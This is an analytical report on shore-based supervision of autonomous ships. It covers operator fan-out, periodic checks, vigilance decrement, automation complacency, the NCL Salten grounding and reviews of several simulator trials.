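Alarms come at random, so several ships can need attention at once, whereas fan-out assumes that they need it one after another. Suppose an operator has six ships, each of which raises an alarm every 12 hours on average, and each alarm takes 30 minutes to handle. While the operator deals with one ship, the other five together raise alarms at an average rate of 5/12 per hour, or about 0.21 per half hour. The chance of at least one more alarm in that half hour is 1 − e^(−0.21), or about 19%.

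| Ships per operator | Time between alarms from each ship | Chance of a second alarm during the first | Share of operator's time spent on alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 hours | 8% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 12 hours | 19% | 25% |
| 11 | 12 hours | 34% | 46% |
| 6 | 1,000 hours | 0.25% | 0.3% |

If six ships each raised an alarm every 12 hours, the operator would face overlapping alarms about twice a day. At the alarm rate MUNIN's planners expected, this would happen once in seven or eight years. Nobody has yet measured the actual alarm rate on a working fleet.

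Alarms also take time away from checks. An operator who spends a quarter of the shift on alarms can't also keep up MUNIN's full hourly round. The checks will get shorter or later, so a fault that triggers no alarm on one ship will go unnoticed for longer when the operator is handling alarms from another.

Colleagues can take over much of this load. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022) proposes that several operators share all the ships, with software assigning tasks according to how busy each person is. MUNIN's plan for 30 ships has six operators on duty. If any of them could answer any alarm, all six would be busy when a new alarm arrived only about 0.2% of the time, even if each ship raised an alarm every 12 hours. However, the person who answers may know nothing about the ship.

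These figures assume that alarms on different ships are unrelated. But one storm can affect several ships in the same area, a satellite failure can cut off many at once, and a faulty software update can affect the whole fleet. Sharing the work helps least then, because everyone is busy at once. The number of ships per operator should therefore depend on which ships are likely to have problems at the same time, as well as on the average number of alarms. MUNIN's researchers tested simultaneous events on six simulated ships.

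### Fixed, adjusted or on call

A fixed schedule is the easiest to verify. An owner can promise that an operator will check each ship at least every hour, and an inspector can confirm it from the log. But the operator spends as much time on a ship in an empty ocean as on one approaching a strait.

An adjusted schedule avoids this. Porathe would give an operator six ships in the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters and probably only one during mooring. Planners can arrange much of this in advance, since they know where each ship will be and how busy those waters usually are. If each check still takes ten minutes, an operator with three ships instead of six can check each one every half hour.

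If the schedule is adjusted to the risk, a silent fault can make a ship seem safer than it is and reduce the number of checks. For example, if the software that rates the traffic overlooks small boats, the ship will get fewer checks when it needs more. The rating should therefore also draw on other information, such as the season, the location and the ship's record of faults.

The third option is to look closely only when something happens. The Norwegian company Kongsberg Maritime has designed an onshore workstation for a chief engineer responsible for three vessels. According to Dry Bulk's *Kongsberg steps towards autonomous vessel operation*, the engineer can use it to monitor and control the power supply, ballast water and deck machinery. Seawork's *Significant step as ‘Chief-to-Shore’ approved in principle* reports that a summary of all three vessels stays in view, and that the display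 switches to a "high attention mode" when one of them needs help. The master and navigator remain aboard during the tests.

This uses the engineer's time well, but if nobody opens the data from a ship that appears healthy, a silent fault can last indefinitely. The shared-operator proposal has the same weakness, because it assumes a stage at which ships no longer need permanent supervision and a person steps in only in very rare situations. That may be reasonable once owners know how often the automation fails silently, but they can't learn this from alarms.

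The safest arrangement is probably a fixed maximum interval between checks, which the centre shortens when the risk rises and alarms can interrupt at any time. This limit also has to apply when the operator is busy, so someone else must take over the checks during a long alarm.

Very few projects have published an interval between checks. MUNIN's is one check per ship per hour, though accounts of the routine differ. In one version, the operator actively monitors each of the six ships for five minutes, then passively monitors all of them for 30 minutes. Each ship still gets one check an hour, but for half the ten minutes it would get if the hour were divided equally among the ships. No rule appears to set a maximum interval.

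Recent practice has focused more on how many ships each operator supervises. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the Norwegian operator Massterly received approval to run one vessel from shore in July 2025, moved to two per operator in October and began a trial with three in February 2026. Adding one ship at a time is close to the direct test of fan-out that Olsen and Goodrich recommend. So far Massterly has reached three ships, half the six MUNIN planned, and they still have crew aboard. The published milestones do not include how often the operator looks closely at a ship that has raised no alarm.

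## Does an operator who is rarely needed lose the ability to step in?

Scheduled checks are useful only if the person making them can still notice trouble and knows how to respond. That person would get little practice. If each ship sent a request for help once every 1,000 hours, as MUNIN's planners expected, an operator with six ships and eight-hour shifts would handle one request about every 21 shifts, or roughly one a month. If each ship also developed a fault that triggered no alarm every 2,000 hours, an operator making six checks an hour would make about 2,000 checks for every new fault of this kind.

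Research on automation describes four ways people get worse at supervising it: their attention fades, they trust the machine too much, they lose track of the situation, and they forget how to do the job by hand. Periodic checks should help with fading attention, but they make it harder to keep track of the situation. Anyone who supervises automation, even continuously, risks trusting it too much and losing manual skills.

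### How quickly attention fades

During the Second World War, British aircrews searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more radar signals the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, notes that the airmen were well trained and had every reason to try hard. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why their performance declined.

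*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of the two-hour test and more slowly after that. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early drop at about 10%. Across many later experiments, this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

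These results don't transfer directly to a shore centre, because Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, while a drifting pressure reading stays on the screen. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the early research and found no decline for signals that remain in view. This is encouraging for operators looking for silent faults, whether they watch continuously or check once an hour.

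Silent faults are far rarer than any signal in a laboratory, and people find rare signals harder to detect. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* compares people who had 16 targets to find in each 110-second block with people who had only two. The share of targets missed fell from 29% to about 17% in the frequent condition as people got used to the task, but rose from 40% to 76% in the rare condition. The 76% figure is imprecise because it rests on so few targets. Even the rare condition had about 65 targets an hour, while an operator with six ships might have one silent fault to find in two months of shifts.

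Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. People may become less able to tell a signal from its background, which researchers call a loss of sensitivity, or they may see just as well but want stronger evidence before they report anything. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a count of detected signals doesn't distinguish between the two.

Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline in detection to growing caution. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis that found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, more recent studies tend to point back to caution, together with lapses in which the person stops paying attention altogether. In *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still treated the cause as an open problem.

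Caution about stepping in may be the worse danger for operators ashore. An operator who has found no problems in 1,000 checks could notice an odd reading and decide it is probably nothing. A clearer display would not help much, because the operator has already seen the reading.

### Trusting a machine that is nearly always right

Researchers call over-trust in automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as monitoring an automated system, checking it less often than one should, and performing badly as a result. Both experts and novices do this.

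Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment in 1993. Participants did two flight tasks by hand while automation watched the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at catching the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When the gauges were their only task, they caught failures well in both cases.

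*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a later experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the job manually, so making the automation less reliable does not solve the problem.

Some recent evidence suggests the opposite. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and react strongly when it isn't. Both findings could hold if people judge automation by the errors they can see. A false alarm is obvious, so an operator who gets many of them may come to distrust the alarms. But until somebody finds a silent fault or it does damage, the green panel appears to have been right, so the same operator could trust it too much.

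A fixed schedule removes one component of complacency because the operator no longer decides how often to look, but it can't make the operator look carefully. The 1993 experiment suggests that operators should put other work aside during a check, even if they are free to do it between checks.

### Losing track and losing skill

People who leave decisions to automation also lose track of what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge, helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had gone from working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

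This is also a problem for continuous monitoring, because someone who watches a screen all day without making decisions is passive too. But someone monitoring continuously has had the chance to see how the situation developed over the last hour. Under MUNIN's timetable, the operator spends 50 minutes away from each ship between checks, and a ship at 16 knots covers about 13 nautical miles in that time. Other vessels will have come and gone, and the operator may be thinking about five other ships.

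An alarm also brings too much information at once. Porathe expects boredom to be the greater risk with mature automation, but in Hansa he also warns of overload when an operator suddenly calls up everything needed to understand a problem. When *Viking Sky* lost power, its crew, who were aboard and already knew about the storm, had to deal with up to 1,000 alarms in the engine control room (Linington, 2024, *Viking Sky near grounding report*).

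Operators lose skill more slowly. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the hard ones. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one. Yet the machine hands over control when something unusual has happened, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual. Her paper presents an argument without an experiment, so it doesn't estimate how quickly skills fade. Porathe asks how long an experienced deck officer would take to forget how a large ship handles in heavy seas, but he doesn't have an answer.

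Periodic checking clearly weakens an operator's ability to step in more than an ordinary bridge watch does. Switching to it from continuous monitoring from shore makes little difference, because automation steers the ship in both cases and reading a radar screen does not teach an operator to bring a ship alongside.

The first remote operators have years of experience at sea, but their successors may not. Porathe notes that around 1900, cadets still needed time on ocean-going sailing ships to qualify as masters, although steam was replacing sail. As sailing ships became scarce, the Finnish owner Gustaf Erikson kept a fleet of them going with apprentices who paid for their places. Unmanned shipping could create a similar shortage of places to learn. Porathe hopes software can store some of the old knowledge, but says nobody yet knows whether it can.

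### The case for letting people look away

The argument for periodic checking starts from the decline that Mackworth measured. If people watch uneventful screens badly, an owner who pays them to do it for a whole shift gets less safety than expected from the staffing plan. Software doesn't get tired, so it can do the constant watching while people make short, deliberate inspections, and operators can hear an alarm without watching a screen. A ten-minute check also ends before the 15-minute point, by which at least half of the usual decline has occurred. The operator can then get up, talk to a colleague or do something else.

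Experiments support the value of breaks. Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's studies, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline in performance. Urging people to pay more attention had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions.

MUNIN's own timetable would lose much of this advantage, because an operator would go from one quiet ship to the next for the entire shift. Changing ships may refresh attention a little, but the operator would get no rest. Giving each operator three ships would leave half of every hour free, which is best for attention, but the owner would then need about twice as many operators and would lose part of the saving.

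### The *NCL Salten* grounding

Any comparison should also count the failures of continuous human watch. On 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* was sailing up the Trondheimsfjord in Norway with 16 people aboard. The second officer was alone on watch and later told investigators that he had fallen asleep (Trøndelag Police District, *Politiet har siktet en person etter at lasteskip gikk på grunn*, 2025).

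The ship missed a turn and continued straight at about 16 knots until it ran ashore at Byneset, outside Trondheim. Riviera's *Container ship runs aground next to a house in Norway* gives the time as about 05:15. Schuler (2025) reports in *Second Officer Charged in Containership’s Grounding Near Norwegian Home* that the ship stopped seven metres from a cabin. Nobody was hurt. A man in a house next to the ship slept through the grounding until a neighbour woke him.

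To prevent this, ships carry a bridge navigational watch alarm, which requires the officer to respond every few minutes, for example by pressing a button. If nobody responds, it sounds on the bridge and then calls other people aboard. Norwegian inspectors who examined *NCL Salten* after salvors refloated it found that its alarm had been off before and during the grounding, according to Maritime Danmark's *Flere alvorlige fejl om bord på NCL Salten*. The officer had already said that he heard no alarm. A spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority said that the accident might never have happened with the alarm on, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025).

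The inspectors also found that the ship's safety management system did not meet requirements. Police charged the officer with negligent navigation and investigated whether enough people were on the bridge and whether the crew had had the required rest. A contributor to a seafarers' forum thread, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, wrote that the lookout had gone off watch at 04:20, citing the officer's statement or the logbook. If so, the officer had been alone for almost an hour.

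*NCL Salten* was supposed to have continuous human supervision, but its bridge was in practice unattended, with no working alarm and with land ahead. Lehtovaara and Tervo's conditions for an empty bridge would have ruled this out. Automation that followed a voyage plan should have made the turn that the ship missed.

The accident doesn't show that periodic checking is safer, because a single case can't give a failure rate for either arrangement. An hourly check from shore would probably not have prevented it, since a ship in a fjord can go from a safe course to the rocks within minutes. Even with a watch alarm that required a response every ten minutes, a ship at 16 knots would travel about 2.7 nautical miles before the alarm began to sound if the officer fell asleep just after responding.

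*NCL Salten* is more useful as evidence of what happens to safeguards that depend on people's cooperation. *BBC Marmara report and safety flyer published* (2023), from the British accident investigators at MAIB, announced a flyer on navigational safeguards that crews had circumvented, a problem found in several investigations. The report published with it covered another cargo ship, which had grounded off the west coast of Scotland in July 2021.

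The same thing could happen to a periodic check. A centre can require an operator to open nine green panels every hour and click to confirm it, but after several hundred uneventful rounds the operator may click without really looking, and the log would still show every check as complete. Car makers have had a similar problem with systems that detect a driver's hands by the force on the steering wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can fool these systems by fixing an object to the wheel.

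### Displays that bring the operator back

Porathe's "quickly getting into the loop" display is an alert screen meant for an operator who has been attending to other ships. It counts down to the automation's next action.

The screen is for decisions that lie one to ten minutes ahead. Porathe thinks nobody should have to make a split-second decision from shore, so the automation must handle anything more urgent. The automation may already be carrying out its preferred solution when the screen opens, so the ship loses less time if the operator is slow.

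In Porathe's example, a small ferry has to give way to a boat coming from the right. A solid green line marks the turn the automation has chosen, and a number shows the automation's level of certainty. Dashed green lines mark other manoeuvres that obey the collision regulations, and yellow and red lines mark those that don't. The operator clicks a line to change the plan.

The design addresses the right problem by giving the operator a summary of the situation instead of hundreds of alarms. But the pandemic kept Porathe from interviewing potential users, and his paper reports no test of the design.

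More evidence exists on automation that shows its intentions, but it is mixed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people seem to become complacent more readily when an aid does not explain its behaviour. In shipping, however, the review by Zhang and colleagues found that added explanations do not consistently improve situation awareness. A good explanation may help an operator find a mistake, but it may also make a mistaken decision look more convincing.

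### Checks that require an answer

A check is harder to fake if the operator has to give an answer that is not already on the screen. The centre could ask the operator to estimate how much fuel the ship has used since the last check and then compare the estimate with the reading, or to name the vessel most likely to come close in the next hour. These questions would also make the operator work on the problem, and Endsley and Kiris's results suggest that this keeps people aware.

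Barthelsson and Sagefjord (2017), in *Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre*, recommend that designers draw on established bridge routines. An officer on watch frequently checks the ship's course, position and speed, partly to stay aware of the situation. A remote operator could make these checks during each visit instead of only reading their results.

Feedback would make such questions more useful. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a test in which some participants were regularly told how well they were doing. Participants' ability to tell targets from non-targets fell by 0.40 on a standardised scale with feedback and by 1.09 without it. The feedback group also became less reluctant than the other group to report a target. The test lasted 18 minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit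 would last through months of night shifts.

Ordinary work at a shore centre would provide almost no feedback, because there would be so few faults to find. The centre could plant simulated faults, and one per shift would give an operator about 40 times as many to find as the real fault rate in the earlier example would. *Vigilance and Target Detection* offers indirect evidence that this would help, since people who first practised with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. The centre would have to plant the faults in a copy of the ship's data and make sure that nobody dismissed a real fault as a test.

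### Drills, shifts and other work

Planted faults train people to notice trouble, but people also need practice in dealing with it. Discussing the investigation of *Viking Sky*, Linington reports that gaps in emergency training made restoring power time-consuming. A remote operator who takes one real call a month, and rarely steers during it, would have to get almost all their practice in a simulator. It is unclear how often operators would need such drills, since nobody has measured how fast their skills fade.

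Most of the vigilance decrement happens within about half an hour, so a six-hour shift has nearly the same problem as an eight-hour one. Breaks within the shift matter more than its length. Long shifts do cause fatigue, and the British rules that Barthelsson and Sagefjord summarise give seafarers at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any week. An operator ashore can sleep at home, without engine noise or a rolling bunk, but night shifts would still be tiring.

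Other work can keep people alert, up to a point. In a 1959 experiment by the psychologist Paul Bakan, people on a watch-keeping task missed fewer signals when they had an extra job that kept them attentive. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes less consistent results when researchers made the watching itself more complicated. When people monitored three displays, their performance declined faster than usual. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. More mental effort improved performance only up to a fairly low level, beyond which it got worse again.

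Together with Parasuraman's results, this suggests that operators should do their other work between checks, choosing tasks they can drop at once. Planning the next part of a voyage for one of their own ships would probably be better than unrelated paperwork, because when the alarm went off they would already be thinking about where that ship was and what lay ahead of it.

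## What have simulator trials shown?

Laboratory tasks with clock hands and engine gauges leave out most of what a ship's officer knows and does, so several research groups have tested navigators with simulated ships. There are only a few of these trials, and most had fewer than 15 participants. None compares different intervals between checks, so each tests only part of periodic checking, such as returning after an alarm, watching several ships at once or noticing a fault that the automation has missed.

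### An empty bridge in the simulator

*Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges* (Kaarstad, Holte and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest trial, which studied the version in which the crew stay aboard. Eight experienced navigators completed four realistic scenarios in a full-mission simulator, a copy of a ship's bridge with working controls and a view of the sea. They worked under two conditions, one with a continuous watch and the other with a bridge that could be left empty for a time. The researchers measured their performance, workload and situation awareness, and interviewed them afterwards.

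The results were broadly similar with both kinds of bridge. The only hint of a difference was that navigators seemed somewhat better at projection, or predicting what will happen next, with the empty bridge. Kaarstad and colleagues call this advantage tentative because the sample was so small. Perhaps an officer who is about to leave the bridge has to think harder about the next hour than one who is staying, but the trial did not test that explanation.

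The similarity is tentative for the same reason. If one navigator in ten handled the return to the bridge dangerously badly, a trial with eight navigators would include no such person 43% of the time and so miss the problem. Averages are also a poor guide to the slowest person's response time, which determines whether it is safe to leave the bridge.

In the interviews, the navigators worried about how far to trust the automation, whether they would notice a failure, and how quickly they could work out what was happening after an alarm. They thought the arrangement might need new training, displays and decision support. Kaarstad and colleagues conclude that it may be feasible within a narrow operational envelope if designers pay careful attention to these issues. That seems fair. The trial gives no reason to abandon the idea, but a trial with eight people can't show that an empty bridge is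 as safe as a manned one.

It is also weaker evidence about ships with nobody aboard, because these navigators had only one ship to think about and could return to its bridge. An operator ashore may have six ships and can't go to the bridge of any of them.

More evidence on crewed ships may come from a joint industry project on bridges that the crew leave for periods. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN is coordinating the project, which began on 9 April 2026, according to SWZ|Maritime's *ALERT JIP researches unattended navigation spaces* (2026). It begins with an analysis of the tasks that officers perform on the bridge.

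### One ship or several

For supervision from shore, the most carefully controlled experiment is by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They recruited 32 people, some of them navigators and others video gamers, and varied four more things:

- whether the participant supervised one vessel or three
- whether the participant monitored passively for 5 minutes or 30 before anything happened
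- whether the participant had 20 seconds or 60 to deal with the critical event
- whether a decision support system was available

Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If the researchers used each combination once, each main comparison was between two groups of 16 people.

Each participant had to step in twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to notice the event and take control without a prompt.

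Participants performed worse when they had three vessels instead of one, only 20 seconds, or no decision support. The longer monitoring period affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. Gamers and navigators both brought useful skills, and neither group did better overall. This is some evidence that a remote operator can manage a short intervention without years at sea, though it can't show how a gamer would judge a storm or a failing engine.

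An earlier version of the paper, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), was less reassuring about monitoring time, reporting that it affected performance in combination with time pressure. It also reported an advantage for gamers in combination with the number of vessels and decision support. Combined effects like these are hard to establish with 32 people, because splitting the group by two factors leaves about eight in each part. The possible effect of monitoring time still deserves attention, because periodic checking could produce a long quiet spell followed by a sudden emergency.

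Both time limits in the experiment were short compared with the one to ten minutes that Porathe's alert screen is meant for. With ten minutes to respond, an operator with three ships might do as well as an operator with one. But three ships is only half the number MUNIN planned for each operator.

For the master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) asked 13 men to monitor one, three or six simulated vessels at MARIN. They included students, working and former mariners, and staff who monitor port traffic. Each completed four half-hour sessions. The first was uneventful. In the others, another vessel broke the collision rules, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or the rudder failed. Arholm left out audible alarms and pop-up messages so that participants would not rely on them.

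| Vessels monitored | Awareness score (lower is better) | Workload score (lower is lighter) | Average reaction time | Average closest distance in the tightest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds | 0.11 nautical miles (about 200 metres) |
| 3 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds | 0.03 nautical miles (about 55 metres) |
| 6 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds | 0.02 nautical miles (about 35 metres) |

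Participants handling more than one vessel felt that they were less aware and had a heavier workload. Nearly all of the change came with the increase from one vessel to three, rather than from three to six. Arholm concluded that the interface did not support adequate awareness of more than one vessel.

The objective measures are less clear. Each group had only four or five people, and the differences between groups in reaction time and closest distance were not statistically significant. In another scenario, the three-vessel group kept the greatest distance. The distances in the table are still alarming, because 35 metres is almost no margin between two ships, and even the single-vessel group averaged only 200 metres.

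Arholm's status display was also cruder than the one MUNIN designed. Because of technical problems, it could only change colour to show a general error, and the participant then had to find out what was wrong. Part of the difficulty may therefore be due to this display rather than the number of ships.

*Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026) describes the most recent multi-ship test, from Japan's MEGURI2040 programme. A captain monitored four vessels using replayed navigation data, along with charts, plans and sound from inside and outside the ships. An eye tracker recorded where the captain looked, and other sensors measured heart activity and body movement. Over six scenarios in two days, the captain's gaze depended on how congested the water was, and mental workload stayed stable.

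The finding that workload stayed stable with four ships comes from only one expert, who was watching replays. Murai adds that operators need experience of the ship and the sea area, and the skill to combine data that arrive from different instruments with different delays. For example, if a radar picture is a few seconds older than the camera picture beside it, the same boat will appear in two slightly different places, and the operator has to recognise it as one boat.

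These trials consistently show that supervising several ships is harder than supervising one, at least with the displays available so far, but they don't establish how many ships one operator can safely supervise. In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could supervise several vessels robustly in realistic conditions. They also noted that most remote centres still had one operator for each vessel.

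### Map or camera?

An operator with three ships also has to decide where to look. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) tracked the gaze of eight trained navigators, four from a ferry company and four from Norway's vessel traffic service. They averaged 22 years of maritime experience. Each supervised three unmanned cargo ships crossing the Oslofjord at the same time, a 5.3-nautical-mile passage that took about 12 minutes.

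One screen showed a wide map, another showed a more detailed map, and a third showed the video from each ship. At times, haze cut visibility to less than a mile. The researchers included several awkward situations, such as a leisure boat on a collision course that appeared on the map but not in the ship's camera view. At the end, one ship failed to slow down, and it hit the dock at 10 knots.

Eye-tracking data from two participants were unusable. Of the other six, five spent between 60% and 90% of the time looking at the maps, and the sixth slightly preferred video. All six favoured the map during the first minute, which makes sense because they were trying to locate three ships.

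As the leisure boat came closer, the participants looked more at the video. Only four participants' data were good enough to analyse this moment, and three of those four looked back at the map after the boat made an evasive turn. Five of the six participants focused their gaze around the ship in danger. This is natural in an emergency, but it leaves less attention for the other two ships, and Høstmark and colleagues call for more research on tunnel vision.

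The whole crossing was a recording, so the participants could not intervene and instead told the researchers what they would have done. The trial can therefore suggest how to arrange the screens, but it can't show whether an operator who saw the leisure boat would have avoided it. The lesson for periodic checking is that the operator needs both the camera image and the map. An operator using only the camera would not have seen the boat at first, and an operator can't confirm from a map alone what kind of object a symbol represents.

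The University of York's *Boundaries of autonomy* describes a British project on ships near the coast. The project examined whether an onshore operator's wider view can reveal hazardous deviations in time for someone to act. It used simulations, real-life conditions and shadow trials with maritime practitioners. The shadow trials helped identify concerns that developers need to address before autonomous ships enter service.

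### A compass that drifts

The best test of a silent fault used continuous watchkeeping on a single ship. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), researchers at Newcastle University put 60 seafarers through a half-hour watch in a bridge simulator. Half were qualified officers, and the rest were cadets with at least 12 months at sea. The ship steered west on autopilot while each participant kept watch and filled in a workbook, much as an officer does paperwork on a real watch.

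After 12 and a half minutes, the gyrocompass that gives the autopilot the ship's heading began to drift, and the ship turned left by one degree a minute. By the end it was about 17 degrees off course, but the faulty compass still showed the original heading. Anyone who compared that compass with the second gyrocompass and the electronic chart could see the true course. At 25 minutes, an alarm warned that the ship had strayed too far from its planned track.

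Only 18 of the 60 participants recognised the fault, nine of them before the alarm. Eight switched the autopilot to the working compass, and three went on to diagnose the fault correctly. The fastest participant took 399 seconds, nearly seven minutes, to recognise the fault.

This is a poor result for continuous monitoring. The participants were at the controls throughout, had one ship to look after and knew that someone was observing them, but this did not guarantee that they would compare two instruments. The researchers think that even fewer people would notice the fault on a real voyage.

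A scheduled check could do better if it required the operator to compare the two compasses, because the operator would find a large enough difference in seconds. But it could also do just as badly. If an hourly check had the same 15% chance of revealing a silent fault as this watch did before the alarm, the average fault would last 6.2 hours by the earlier formula, and a ship at 16 knots would cover about 100 nautical miles in that time. The detection rates of 25% to 100% in the earlier examples may therefore have been too high.

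The experiment was mainly designed to compare two five-minute training videos. One explained the technology, including the autopilot, radar and electronic chart. The other covered situation awareness, complacency and the tendency to trust automation too much. Half the people who saw the video about behaviour recognised the fault, compared with a tenth of those who saw the technical one. Which video people saw seemed to matter more than their rank.

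That is a large difference for five minutes of training, but the participants watched the video immediately before entering the simulator, so its warning about complacency may have helped partly by hinting that something would go wrong. The researchers did not test whether the video would still help a week later. Even a temporary effect could be useful, because a shore centre can repeat a short reminder before each round of checks, although operators might come to ignore it.

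The result also fits an earlier, smaller experiment by Pazouki and colleagues. Arholm reports that the experiment had 12 participants, and that only one of those without specific training recognised an automation failure that came without an alarm.

Participants in the Newcastle trial who missed the fault scored slightly higher on questions about situation awareness than those who found it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, Arholm found that people who felt more aware believed they had performed better, but their sense of awareness was not significantly related to how far they kept from other ships. High scores on awareness questionnaires, which MUNIN's tests relied on heavily, are therefore weak evidence that an operator would catch a silent fault.

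### What MUNIN tested

MUNIN's researchers tested their shore centre in Warnemünde, Germany, in September 2014 and February 2015, and at Chalmers University in Sweden in May 2015. Their main hypothesis was that one operator could monitor and control six unmanned vessels at once. MacKinnon and colleagues divided this hypothesis into narrower claims and separately tested the software for steering a ship from shore.

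| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Operators can let the coastal crew disembark and start autonomous sailing in normal conditions | Not declined |
| One operator can handle six ships even when two events happen at once | Inconclusive, provisionally not declined |
| An operator has time to understand the situation, take direct control and evade a vessel 4 nautical miles away | Not declined |
| Operators can deal with an engine malfunction and change the voyage plan | Not declined |
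| Operators can bring a crew aboard and prepare the ship for manual control | Not declined |
| The support system allows safe, exact steering from shore with a two-second delay | Declined |

"Not declined" means that the researchers found no grounds in the tests to reject a claim, which is much weaker than confirming it, especially when a trial is small. If operators failed in one in five close encounters, a single test would still go well 80% of the time, and three in a row would go well about half the time. To support the claim properly, the researchers would have needed to set a maximum failure rate in advance and run enough encounters to rule out a higher one.

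*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a very small trial. It lasted two days and involved four master mariners and an engineer, who had about two hours to get to know the system. The participants took turns as operator and captain. Only one pair handled each scenario, so the trial included a single collision encounter, in which the other ship failed to give way.

The operator in that encounter later admitted, "I called the captain late." He had believed he could resolve the problem alone, and he had no rule for when to ask for help. The captain then had to catch up on a situation he had not been following. Two ships 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots meet in eight minutes, and a delay in calling for help can use up much of that time.

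The system also failed to raise an alarm in some cases when it should have. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks, and another participant said that without sound, "we probably would miss it." Badly chosen thresholds delayed some alarms. One participant complained that the system "creates panic." Some of these problems came from unfinished software, so a later version might do better.

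Man and colleagues concluded that alarm thresholds from a ship's bridge may not suit a shore centre. An officer on the bridge has been following events, while a remote operator starts later and needs an earlier warning. The researchers also wanted alarms to show which way a situation was heading, not only a colour. Their findings don't contradict MUNIN's official results, but they show that operators can have considerable difficulty even when the official result is "not declined".

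The May 2015 session added pressure by presenting several events at once. Participants had to watch six ships and answer routine radio calls. The events included false alarms, departures from the planned route and unidentified objects. However, only one or two ships raised flags in each of the six scenarios, so the test did not reproduce a storm or satellite failure that affects the whole group.

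Participants generally handled the tasks well and found sensible ways to prioritise them, but they reported that the work demanded a lot of concentration. MacKinnon and colleagues remained confident in the design but accepted that more complex events could overload an operator, and they asked for further tests. They rated the centre at technology readiness level 3 out of 9, roughly an early proof of concept.

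The remote steering test failed because the operators had not had enough practice with the ship's handling and the software had limited functions. MacKinnon and colleagues also suggest that a three-dimensional view might have given operators a better sense of being aboard.

Some of the problems persisted with better equipment in a later study from the project, *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*. Man, Weber and colleagues (2018) built their prototype on a complete ship's bridge system and tested it with six participants. They still found slow decisions, too much trust in automation and the loss of the physical sense of the ship. They argue that reliable components alone do not make a system that people can use well.

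### What nobody has tested yet

| Trial | Participants | Ships per person | Main result | Main limit for periodic checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaarstad and colleagues | 8 navigators | 1 | Similar results with manned and periodically unmanned bridges | Small sample, crew still aboard |
| Murai | 1 captain | 4 | Stable workload, with gaze dependent on congestion | One person watching replays |
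| *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* | 60 seafarers | 1 | 30% recognised a compass fault, 15% before the alarm | Continuous watch for half an hour |
| Veitch and colleagues | 32 navigators and gamers | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with three ships, less time or no decision support | At most 60 seconds to act |
| Høstmark and colleagues | 8 navigators | 3 | Maps preferred overall, with more use of video under stress | No chance to intervene |
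| Arholm | 13 people with navigation experience | 1, 3 or 6 | Lower awareness and higher workload with more than one ship | Very small groups, crude status display |
| MacKinnon and colleagues, May 2015 session | People with navigation experience | 6 | Inconclusive for two simultaneous events | Flags from at most two ships |

The biggest gap in the simulator trials is that they don't reproduce long quiet periods. MUNIN's operator would wait about a week between requests for help, but the longest wait in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues was 30 minutes. Participants also expect something to happen because they know they are in an experiment, while a real operator in the third quiet week has good reason to expect nothing.

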